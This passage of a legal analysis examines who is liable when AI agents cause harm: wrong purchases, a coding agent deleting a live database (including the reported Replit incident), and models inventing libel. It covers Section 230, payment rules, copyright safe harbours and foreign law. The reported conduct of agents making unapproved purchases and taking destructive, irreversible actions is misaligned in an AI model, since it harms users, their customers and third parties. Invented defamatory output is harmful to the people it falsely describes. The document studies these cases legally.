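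The debit card rules, known as Regulation E, protect the buyer no better. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, a payment is not unauthorized if it was made by a person to whom the consumer gave his card or login, unless he had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Arguing that a program is not a "person" would not help the buyer, because an unauthorized payment must be initiated by a person other than the consumer. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, limits "person" to human beings and organizations. If the agent is only a tool, the buyer initiated the payment himself, and if the provider initiated it, the exclusion applies because the buyer had given the provider his card.

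FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* calls such purchases "misauthorized" and gives the example of an agent buying the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) recommends that the CFPB update Regulation E for agents, and includes orders for the wrong quantity among the mistakes consumers currently cannot dispute.

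A buyer who paid by credit card can also dispute a charge for goods that he did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, so he might refuse the delivery. According to Goodwin, the merchant bears the loss from such disputes in practice. The shop could therefore end up paying for a mistake made by somebody else's software. It could still sue the buyer, since reversing a payment doesn't cancel the contract, but few shops would do so over $4,000.

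Card networks have begun to write their own rules for purchases by AI agents. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight disputed charges, reports in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. The rules require the agent to buy only within the cardholder's criteria, but they set no special procedure for disputes when it doesn't. American Express, by contrast, has promised to protect eligible cardholders from a registered agent's mistakes.

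These protections depend on how the agent pays. Some agents can pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons notes that one system for such payments, Coinbase's x402, settles instantly and gives consumers no right to reverse a payment. A bank transfer generally binds a business even if nobody authorized the payment, as long as the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

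### How far terms of service can shift the loss

The buyer's better claim is against the provider, for breaking its promise to follow his instructions. Neither the payment statutes nor the network rules settle that dispute, so Goodwin expects courts to decide it case by case under the common law. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck his bags. The booking meets all his stated criteria but is useless to him. Case A is easier because the buyer stated both the quantity and the price.

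The provider would rely on its terms of service, which may make the user responsible for every purchase. Courts generally enforce such terms, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that a term putting all responsibility on the user could be unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Terms also cannot remove the right to withdraw under section 10, though that right does not help this buyer.

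A disclaimer is easier to defend if the user saw the order before it went through. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026, the company does not fund refunds unless the law requires it, according to Chargeflow. The Wallet also shows users the items and the total and asks them to approve each purchase, so a buyer who approved twenty printers would have trouble blaming the agent. Without that approval step, a provider would have only the disclaimer to rely on.

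Terms can also decide where the buyer may bring his claim. According to Proskauer, a federal court in *Heidbreder v. Epic Games* (2020) sent a proposed class action over hacked Fortnite accounts to individual arbitration, even though a minor had accepted the terms. Few people will hire a lawyer to arbitrate a $4,000 dispute. The buyer must also take reasonable steps to limit his loss, so if the shop accepts returns, he might recover only the delivery and restocking costs.

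### The firm that lost its database

In case B, the firm's contract with the provider probably limits what the firm can recover. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a firm that paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400.

Courts usually enforce these caps between businesses, except in cases of serious misconduct. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company could not rely on its liability limit if it had been grossly negligent. An agent provider that knew its agent kept deleting live databases, and did nothing, might also lose its cap. A first failure would more likely count as ordinary negligence.

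The firm might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence. Many liability caps cover negligence too, and even without a cap the firm would face the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for financial harm that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Courts reason that parties to a contract could have agreed in advance who would bear the loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change his mortgage.

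### The firm's customers

The provider's cap does not bind the firm's customers, who never agreed to it, but the economic loss rule can also bar their negligence claim. The rule applies to them for a different reason: one careless act can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of strangers.

California's Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether businesses can sue over lost business. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant at an airport lost business because a contractor was slow to finish work on the premises. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the court let it sue, partly because the work was meant to affect that restaurant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes.

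The customers in case B fall between the two. The provider knows that firms use its agent to build services for other people, but it did not set out to serve these customers and may not know who they are. Their claim would probably fail in many states, unless they could show that the provider damaged their property.

Courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as property, and have mostly considered the question in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), the Fourth Circuit held that data and software are not tangible property. Even if the customers won this point, they would still have to show that the records belonged to them and not to the firm.

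The customers might also sue over a defective product, because the maker of a product can be liable without proof of carelessness. American law traditionally defines a product as a tangible thing, and courts disagree about software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a program for assessing whether defendants should stay in jail before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. It also found that the developers plausibly owed users a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable, as Quinn Emanuel reports. (The EU has settled the matter by statute, and its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.)

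But *Garcia* concerned a death, and calling the coding agent a product would not remove the problem of financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case that many states follow, the Supreme Court refused to apply product liability to turbines that had damaged only themselves. The customers could distinguish *East River* because a database is separate from the agent that deletes it, but only if a court accepted that data is property.

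The customers' most practical claim is against the firm, which promised them a working service and, like Air Canada, cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. The firm's own terms may cap its liability. If they don't, it could owe its customers far more than it can recover from the provider.

### A warning that the reader never saw

The supplier in case C has to prove fault as well as falsehood. The best known American ruling on fault in AI libel is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which concerned an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT invented against Walters. The Georgia court ruled against him for three independent reasons (Tedone, 2026, *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*).

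The first was that a reasonable person in the position of Riehl, the journalist who asked for the summary, would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers can include fabrications, and had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings. AEI adds that ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link to the lawsuit he wanted summarized. Within 90 minutes, he worked out that the accusation was false.

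Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce false statements. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability and not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He did not rebut evidence from OpenAI's expert that its efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

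Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was so weak that it offers limited lessons. He also saw a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice.

The supplier has a much stronger case than Walters. It is probably a private figure, so in most states it would have to prove only negligence. It could also show losses if its customers left. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company is seeking more than $100 million in a Minnesota court, according to Quinn Emanuel.

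The provider's warnings would also count for less. In *Walters*, they affected how the person reading the answer would understand it. In case C, any warning would have reached only the user. The 300 contacts received an ordinary email from someone they do business with and had no reason to suspect that a model had made up the news.

The warning might still help to show that the provider took care, because it encourages users to check what the agent writes. But if the agent sends the emails without showing them to the user, he can't catch mistakes in time. The supplier could then name a specific precaution that the provider had left out, such as requiring approval before a mass email, which is the kind of evidence that Walters lacked.

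Another court declined to give warnings the same weight at an early stage of a case. Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 false statements its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and a made-up criminal record. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case because she could not yet tell what warnings Google had shown to whom. She added that in Delaware a plaintiff need not prove that readers believed the statement.

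Adams also gave weight to the fact that Starbuck had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements appeared. She reasoned that if the people responsible for the tools knew about the falsehoods and let them continue, that could be evidence of actual malice. In *Walters*, nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer would be false. *Starbuck* is a ruling on the pleadings under Delaware's lenient standard, so Starbuck may still lose. Google made three arguments for dismissal, none of them based on Section 230.

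### When the user is the wrongdoer

If the user wrote the lie himself, the supplier might accuse the provider of helping him. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes such a claim difficult. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to stop it.

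The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Drawing on common-law principles, it held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and their services had no close connection to the attack. Failing to remove the group did not make them liable without a separate duty to act.

An agent does more for a wrongdoer than Twitter did, since it may choose the recipients and send every message itself. The provider's best argument under *Taamneh* is therefore that it did not know about the wrongdoing. If it offers the same agent to everyone and nobody at the company knows what this user is doing, it is not consciously taking part in the wrong. *Taamneh* would not help a provider that is liable for its own conduct, as when its model invents the insolvency or its agent deletes a database.

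The supplier could instead argue that the provider itself published the user's libel by delivering it. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999). An impostor had opened Prodigy accounts in a teenager's name and used one to send a vulgar email. The court compared Prodigy to a telephone company, held that it had not published the email, and saw no need to decide whether Section 230 applied. A provider that knew about the lie before delivering it would face a greater risk of liability, like a newsstand that knows it is selling a libel.

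### Where immunity would change the result

These are the likely results for each claim, with and without immunity.

| Claim against the provider | Likely result without immunity | Would immunity change the result? | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buyer, for breach of contract | Good claim, unless valid terms put the loss on him | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| B: firm, for breach of contract | Succeeds up to the cap | Yes, but perhaps only for a small sum | Very probably not |
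| B: customers, for negligence | Fails in many states | Usually not | Very probably not |
| C: supplier, if the model invented the claim | Could succeed with proof of carelessness | Yes | Probably not |
| C: supplier, if the user dictated the email and the provider knew nothing | Probably fails | No | Very probably |
| C: supplier, if the user dictated the email and the provider knew it was false | Could succeed | Yes | Very probably |

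The last row is the only one in which Section 230 applies and protects a provider that might otherwise be held liable. Extending immunity to all acts by agents would most affect the buyer in case A and the supplier falsely described as insolvent in the model's output. The customers in case B would lose little, because the economic loss rule already bars most of what they could claim.

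## Safe harbours in copyright law and in other countries

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law or bind foreign courts. An agent provider may therefore need to rely on the safe harbours in copyright law, or on those of the countries where its customers live. These rules are often more specific than Section 230 about what a company may do with other people's material, which makes some cases about agents easier to predict.

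### Four safe harbours for copyright claims

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added section 512 to US copyright law. It protects online services from paying damages for infringement that results from one of four activities:

- passing material along, as a broadband company does;
- keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, known as caching;
- storing material "at the direction of a user", as a video site does;
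- linking to material, as a search engine does.

A company that passes material along keeps its protection only if someone else starts the transmission and the company doesn't choose or change the material. It may choose the recipients only by automatically following another person's request. A company that stores or links to material must remove it promptly after a valid notice. It loses protection if it knows of the infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, and does nothing, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. TechSpot's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for user piracy* notes that every company that relies on section 512 must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

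Section 512 covers only claims for copyright infringement, so it doesn't apply to cases A, B and C, where nobody is complaining about an unlicensed copy. But suppose a user asks an agent to illustrate his company's newsletter, and the agent copies a photographer's picture from another website and posts it on a page that the agent provider hosts. Section 512 could matter if the photographer sued the provider.

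The provider can't rely on the rule for links, because the agent posted a copy, or on the rule for passing material along, because the agent chose the picture. Only the rule for storage is left, and to use it the provider has to show that the user directed the storage.

### Who directed the storage?

Courts have read "at the direction of a user" broadly when software only processes what a user uploads. In *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital* (2013), record companies sued the video site Veoh and its investors. Veoh's software automatically converted users' videos into another format and split them into smaller pieces for streaming. The Ninth Circuit held that Veoh was still storing the videos at its users' direction, because these steps only made the videos easier to watch.

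The same court was more demanding in *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017). Users submitted celebrity photographs to a gossip community on LiveJournal, and moderators led by a LiveJournal employee published about a third of them. A photo agency sued over some of the published pictures. The court held that if the moderators were acting as LiveJournal's agents, a jury might find that LiveJournal had posted the pictures, even though users had submitted them. It contrasted automatic processing with the moderators' "extensive, manual, and substantive" work.

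An AI agent's choice of a photograph is automatic, like Veoh's conversions, but it is also substantive, like the moderators' selections. The second similarity seems more important to me because Veoh's users had picked every video, whereas the newsletter's owner never saw the photograph before the agent posted it. If he had uploaded the photograph himself and told the agent to put it on page two, the storage would be at his direction.

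The provider might do better to argue that the user made the copy, as Cablevision argued in *Cartoon Network*, though asking for "a picture" is much vaguer than choosing a programme to record.

### What *Cox* leaves for section 512 to do

Section 512 matters less since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Cox, a broadband company, received more than 160,000 notices over about two years that its subscribers were sharing pirated music, but it disconnected very few subscribers. Record companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. In an earlier case, a court had held that Cox did not enforce its policy on repeat infringers seriously enough to qualify for the safe harbour.

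All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement, meaning liability for helping someone else infringe, requires intent. To prove intent, a plaintiff must show that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not just that the company knew some customers infringed.

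The record companies argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if companies like Cox were not liable without it. Justice Thomas replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". Dinsmore's *In Landmark Decision, SCOTUS Shuts the Door on Expansive Copyright Liability* explains that Congress wrote into section 512 that failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a company's other defences. Losing Section 230 immunity likewise does not count against a company's other defences.

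Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, she thought it would "eviscerate" the safe harbour, because a broadband company no longer needs to police its subscribers to avoid liability. She is largely right about broadband companies, but Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most services to keep following the DMCA for an extra layer of protection.

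Section 512's extra protection is useful because *Cox* concerned only liability for helping others infringe. A company that makes a copy itself can be liable even if it did not intend to infringe and was not careless, and section 512 can protect a host from that claim. A company can also be vicariously liable if it profits from infringement it could have stopped. Section 512 offers less protection against that claim, because a host that profits directly from infringement it can control usually loses the safe harbour.

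The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. The ruling could help a provider if a user orders its agent to collect pirated films. It would not help much with the newsletter, because the photographer would argue that the provider infringed directly when its software chose and copied the picture. A provider that advertises its agent as a tool for removing watermarks might lose even under *Cox*, since a court could find that service tailored to infringement.

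### The European exemptions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) carries over three liability exemptions from the e-commerce directive of 2000. They resemble the first three safe harbours in section 512 but apply to almost every kind of unlawful content, including libel.

Article 4 protects a mere conduit, which is a service that transmits information or provides access to a network. To qualify, the service must not start the transmission, select the recipients, or select or modify the information. Article 5 protects caching on similar terms. Article 6 protects hosting, meaning the storage of information that a user provided, as long as the host does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Under all three articles, courts can order a company to stop an infringement even when it owes no damages. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty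 to monitor.

In case C, the provider has a good claim to be a conduit under Article 4 if the user wrote the false sentence in the dictated email and listed the 300 addresses. Article 4 does not depend on knowledge, so a warning from the supplier would not by itself make the provider liable for damages. But if the agent picked the 300 contacts, the provider loses Article 4's protection because the agent selected the recipients. Under Section 230, that choice would probably make no difference.

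The provider could then rely on Article 6 if it also stores the user's messages, but that exemption ends when it learns that the content is illegal. If the agent's model invented the insolvency, no user provided that information, so neither article applies. According to a recital, part of the DSA's official explanation of its aims, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service itself.

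These safe harbours don't fit cases A and B either, because neither the buyer nor the firm is complaining that a company transmitted or stored something illegal. The complaint in case B is that the company stopped storing something lawful.

### Active services and services that do more than connect people

A European host can lose its exemption from liability even when its users wrote all the content. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), L'Oréal sued eBay over listings that infringed its trade marks. The EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could store listings, set its terms and take a fee without losing the exemption. But eBay would lose it for any offers it promoted or helped sellers to present better, because that active role gave it knowledge or control of them.

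Read broadly, that ruling would threaten the safe harbour of any service that organizes what it displays. But in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court held that automatically indexing and recommending content does not by itself show that a service knows about specific illegal content. An agent that ranks twenty printers from other shops' listings might therefore remain neutral, while one that rewrites a listing to make it more persuasive is more like eBay helping its sellers.

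Two other cases concern whether a company is an online intermediary at all. In *Elite Taxi* (2017), Uber argued that it only connected drivers with passengers. The court held that Uber provided a transport service, because it had created the market for its non-professional drivers and had decisive influence over their conditions, including the maximum fare. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the court accepted that Airbnb was an online intermediary, because hosts could let rooms without it and set their own prices. The court also found that extras such as payment handling did not change the nature of the service.

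A shopping agent looks more like Airbnb than Uber, because shops also sell printers without the agent and set the price themselves. If the agent's provider also chose the sellers, fixed the prices and guaranteed delivery, it would look more like Uber. But being an intermediary only makes the provider eligible for an exemption, much as being an interactive computer service does under Section 230. The provider would still have to show that the harmful information came from a user.

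A platform where consumers buy from traders also loses the hosting exemption for consumer-law claims if it leads an average buyer to think that it is the seller or controls the seller. This rule could apply to an agent that completes a purchase inside its own chat window and barely mentions the shop.

### *Russmedia* and personal data

In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the hosting exemption does not protect a company from its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A user of Russmedia's Romanian marketplace had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered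 Russmedia only a host, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*.

The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) ruled that the marketplace, Russmedia, was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. The court held that before publishing such an advertisement, Russmedia should have identified the sensitive data in it and checked whether the advertiser was the person described in it.

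Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a departure from long-standing case law on hosts. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and especially sensitive data. The duty to check advertisers may well apply only in similar cases. The holding that a host cannot use its exemption to escape the GDPR is harder to limit in this way, and Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as applying equally to the DSA.

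*Russmedia* would not help the supplier in case C, because the GDPR protects people and the supplier is a company. If the emails had said that the supplier's owner was personally bankrupt, she could have a GDPR claim against the agent provider, as long as it had enough control over her data to count as a controller. That claim might not be defeated even though the user authored the lie.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

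LG München I (2026), a regional court ruling, is the European decision closest to the invented email in case C. Google displays AI Overviews, summaries that its own model writes, above ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unexpected bills and frequent changes of name. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands.

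The model had mixed up the business with other companies. One source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's online form, but a similar overview appeared on 10 February.

On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The model had summarized and evaluated the results in its own words and drawn connections that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the model and its algorithms. The court therefore refused Google the hosting exemption in Article 6.

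Google replied that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that readers' ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without opening the paper. They also noted that the victims could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusations. Volokh made a similar point about chatbots and Section 230.

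Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. That theory had a partial precedent in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but only once Google knew that a suggestion might be unlawful. The Munich judges left open whether a similar limit should apply to AI Overviews, because the publishers had already complained.

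The ruling on Article 6 probably mattered less to this outcome than it would in a claim for damages. The publishers had not asked for damages, and the court noted that the DSA allows injunctions even against hosts. Treating the overviews as Google's own did make the injunction easier to obtain, because an ordinary search engine has to act only on obvious violations.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google told the press it would appeal. There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

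Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for the search company in a trade mark case. A perfume company objected that AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court held that the search company was not itself using the trade marks, because it did not steer the content or appear to be advertising its own goods.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach because it is closer to the traditional distinction between intermediaries and authors, and warns that the Munich approach could lead providers to suppress too much. But SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) is right that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin answers largely repeated what the search results contained, whereas the Munich overviews added accusations. Trade mark liability also depends on whether a company is using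 a brand in its own commercial communication, which is a separate question from who made a false statement.

One difference between the invented email in case C and an AI Overview would help the provider. The overview appeared on Google's page as Google's answer, but the email arrives in the user's name, so its readers would think that he wrote it. The court's other reasons still apply, since the accusation exists nowhere else and the provider controls the model that produced it.

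In November 2025 another chamber of the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA. The court accepted that a user who provokes an output could be responsible instead, but not one who types a simple prompt. OpenAI appealed. If German courts applied the same reasoning to libel, a user who tricked an agent into falsely saying that someone was insolvent might be responsible instead.

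### Europe's new rules on defective software

A European agent provider without an exemption may face a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

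But the directive would not help anyone in the three cases. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. The firm in case B is a company, and it used its database for business. The buyer in case A lost only money, and the supplier in case C lost its reputation.

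The claim would be a good one if a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs while tidying her home computer. She could recover the cost of restoring them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove either. In most American states, a user would first have to persuade a court that software is a product and data is property.

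### India, the United Kingdom and China

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information under nearly any law. To qualify, an intermediary must either only provide access to a communication system, or not start the transmission, select the recipient, or select or modify the information. It must also exercise due diligence. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court of India held that a company does not have to remove content until it receives a court order or government notice, so an ordinary complaint carries much less legal weight than in Europe.

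An agent that composes its own commands does more than provide access, and it would probably fail the second test because it selects the information. The Indian government has used the threat of losing section 79 protection to press companies over AI. In January 2026 the IT ministry warned X that it could lose this protection because of the sexualised images Grok was making. Amended rules that took effect in February require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and give platforms three hours to obey official removal orders. These duties concern content and would not determine who should pay for a deleted database.

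The United Kingdom kept the older European exemptions after Brexit, in regulations from 2002, so the analysis of cases A and B is much the same as under the DSA. It also has further defences for libel. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement has a defence if it took reasonable care and had no reason to think it was contributing to a libel. The Act defines an author as the person who originated the statement. If a model originated the statement, the provider could argue that the provider was not the author, but would still have to prove that it took reasonable care.

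The High Court's November 2025 ruling in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* suggests that British judges may resist blaming the user. Early versions of Stability AI's image generator produced some images containing imitations of Getty Images' watermarks. The court found limited trade mark infringement and rejected Stability's attempt to make its users responsible for the marks. Nobody had uploaded a watermark for Stability to pass on, just as nobody supplied the false insolvency in case C.

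In China, the Civil Code makes an online service liable for its users' wrongs if it fails to act after notice, or if it knew or should have known about them. The 2023 rules on generative AI go further by giving providers the responsibilities of a producer of online content. Chinese courts still distinguish between kinds of AI service. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, that its service had generated. In another Ultraman case, the Hangzhou courts treated a platform as having helped an infringer, because a user had uploaded the pictures and used them to train an add-on model. The platform had to pay because it should have noticed the infringement.

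The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a chatbot's false output in a case that became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if the information turned out to be wrong. He sued its provider for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. It classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. He lost because the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

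The buyer in case A would therefore need to prove fault if he brought a similar claim in Hangzhou. The agent's ability to spend twenty times the intended amount without asking would be fairly good evidence of fault. The ruling also shows that a court can treat a company as the producer of its model's output without automatically holding it liable for every mistake.

### How the regimes compare

Each of these laws protects a company only if someone else supplied the harmful material. They differ mainly in what the company may do with that material and what happens after a warning.

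| Law | What someone else must supply | Effect of a warning | A: purchase, and B: deletion | C: email, if the model invented the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 230 | The information behind the claim | None | Almost certainly or very probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| US section 512 | Material that infringes copyright | A host must remove it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
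| EU Digital Services Act | Information that a user sends or stores | A host must act, but a conduit need not | Very probably no protection | Very probably no protection |
| India's section 79 | Third-party information | Usually none without an official order | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| UK regulations of 2002 | Information that a user sends or stores | As in the EU | Very probably no protection | Probably no protection, though the 1996 Act may help a careful provider |
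| China's Civil Code | A user's wrongful act online | The service must act | Probably no protection | Probably no protection, but the supplier must prove fault |

Deletions by AI agents also fall outside all of these safe harbours, because the safe harbours concern information that a company carries or stores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and its action, and deleting information is an action.

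The country matters most when the user dictated the libel. If the provider leaves the libel on a public page after the supplier sends proof that it is false, Section 230 would very probably still protect the provider. In the EU, that proof would end the provider's hosting exemption, and in India the supplier would usually need an official order first. A provider that operates in all three places would have to remove the page for European readers, and would probably find it simplest to remove it for everyone.

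## How immunity changes what developers do

Immunity determines who pays after an agent causes harm, so it also affects how much the provider will spend on preventing that harm. In *Zeran*, Judge Wilkinson feared that liability would make online services suppress lawful speech. The opposite risk is that a provider protected by immunity will leave out a safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

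### A safeguard that is worth its price

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A safeguard that costs the provider $800 a year would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $500. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $1,500 a year. But a provider that cares only about profit will count only its own costs.

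| Rule | Provider's yearly cost without the safeguard | Provider's yearly cost with it | Who would buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $800 | Nobody, unless a user who bears the loss pays for it |
| Provider liable | $2,000 | $1,300 | The provider |
| Only the user liable | $0 | $800 | The user, if he knows the risk and has enough to lose |
| Immunity lost by intervening | $0 | $1,300 | Nobody, unless a user who bears the loss pays even more for it |

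The $1,300 is the price of the safeguard plus the $500 of expected harm that remains. Under negligence law, a provider that took reasonable care would not owe the $500, so it would have even more reason to buy the safeguard.

The second row assumes that the provider pays the full $100,000 every time. If its contract caps its liability at $2,400, as in case B, the safeguard saves it only $36 a year. If there is no cap but half the victims never sue, the safeguard saves it $750 a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. So denying immunity is not enough by itself to get the safeguard built. In case B, the economic loss rule may remove almost as much of the provider's incentive to protect the firm's customers as immunity would.

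Liability can also discourage useful products. Suppose a user pays $1,000 a year for an agent that is worth $3,000 a year to them. A provider that expects to spend $1,300 on safeguards and damages would lose money and might withdraw the agent, even though it does more good than harm. But the provider could instead raise the price to $1,400, and the user would still benefit. AOL could hardly have charged each person who posted a message for the risk that the message created, so the argument in *Zeran* is weaker for agents that people pay to use.

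### Users can bargain, but outsiders cannot

If the user bears the loss, immunity may do less damage than the table suggests. The safeguard saves the user $1,500 and costs the provider $800, so both gain if the user pays the provider an amount between the two. They could still make a deal if the provider would lose its immunity by adding the safeguard. The provider would then want at least $1,300, but the user would pay up to $2,000 because he could recover any loss that still occurred.

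Developers also risk losing users. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones. A public complaint from this one customer was apparently enough to prompt the announcement, although no court had ordered Replit to pay anything.

This works only if users know roughly how large the risk is, and few people who buy an agent could tell a 2% chance of disaster from a 0.5% chance. A provider that adds the safeguard and raises its price may lose customers to a rival whose agent looks the same.

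The supplier in case C has no such bargaining power. It cannot demand that the agent get approval before sending mass emails, and it may not learn that the agent exists until its customers leave. Neither the user nor the provider has a financial reason to consider the supplier's losses unless the law makes one of them pay.

Making only the user pay may not be enough. A user with $30,000 can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves him only $450 a year and he won't spend $800 on it. It would be worth buying only if he had at least $53,000 at risk. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) summarizes a 2005 model by Hay and Spier in which it can be best to make the manufacturer pay whatever an insolvent consumer cannot. But holding only the consumer liable may work better when consumers differ a lot or know things that the manufacturer doesn't.

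Both conditions apply to agents. A private user who sends libellous emails may have little money, which favours holding the provider liable. A firm that gives a coding agent full access to its live database knows more about that danger than the provider does, which favours making the firm bear some of the loss.

The firm's customers in case B have no direct dealings with the provider, but they can demand backups from the firm. If the firm is liable to them, it has a reason to demand safeguards from the provider.

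### Can a company lose immunity by trying to help?

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that, for chatbots and other systems that produce text, current law may resemble the last rule in the table. A system that only quotes web pages looks like a search engine, and courts have usually held search engines immune for the snippets they display. So a company might keep its immunity when its system quotes a page that encourages suicide. If the company trains the model to write something safer, the new text is the company's own, and the company may be liable when the training fails.

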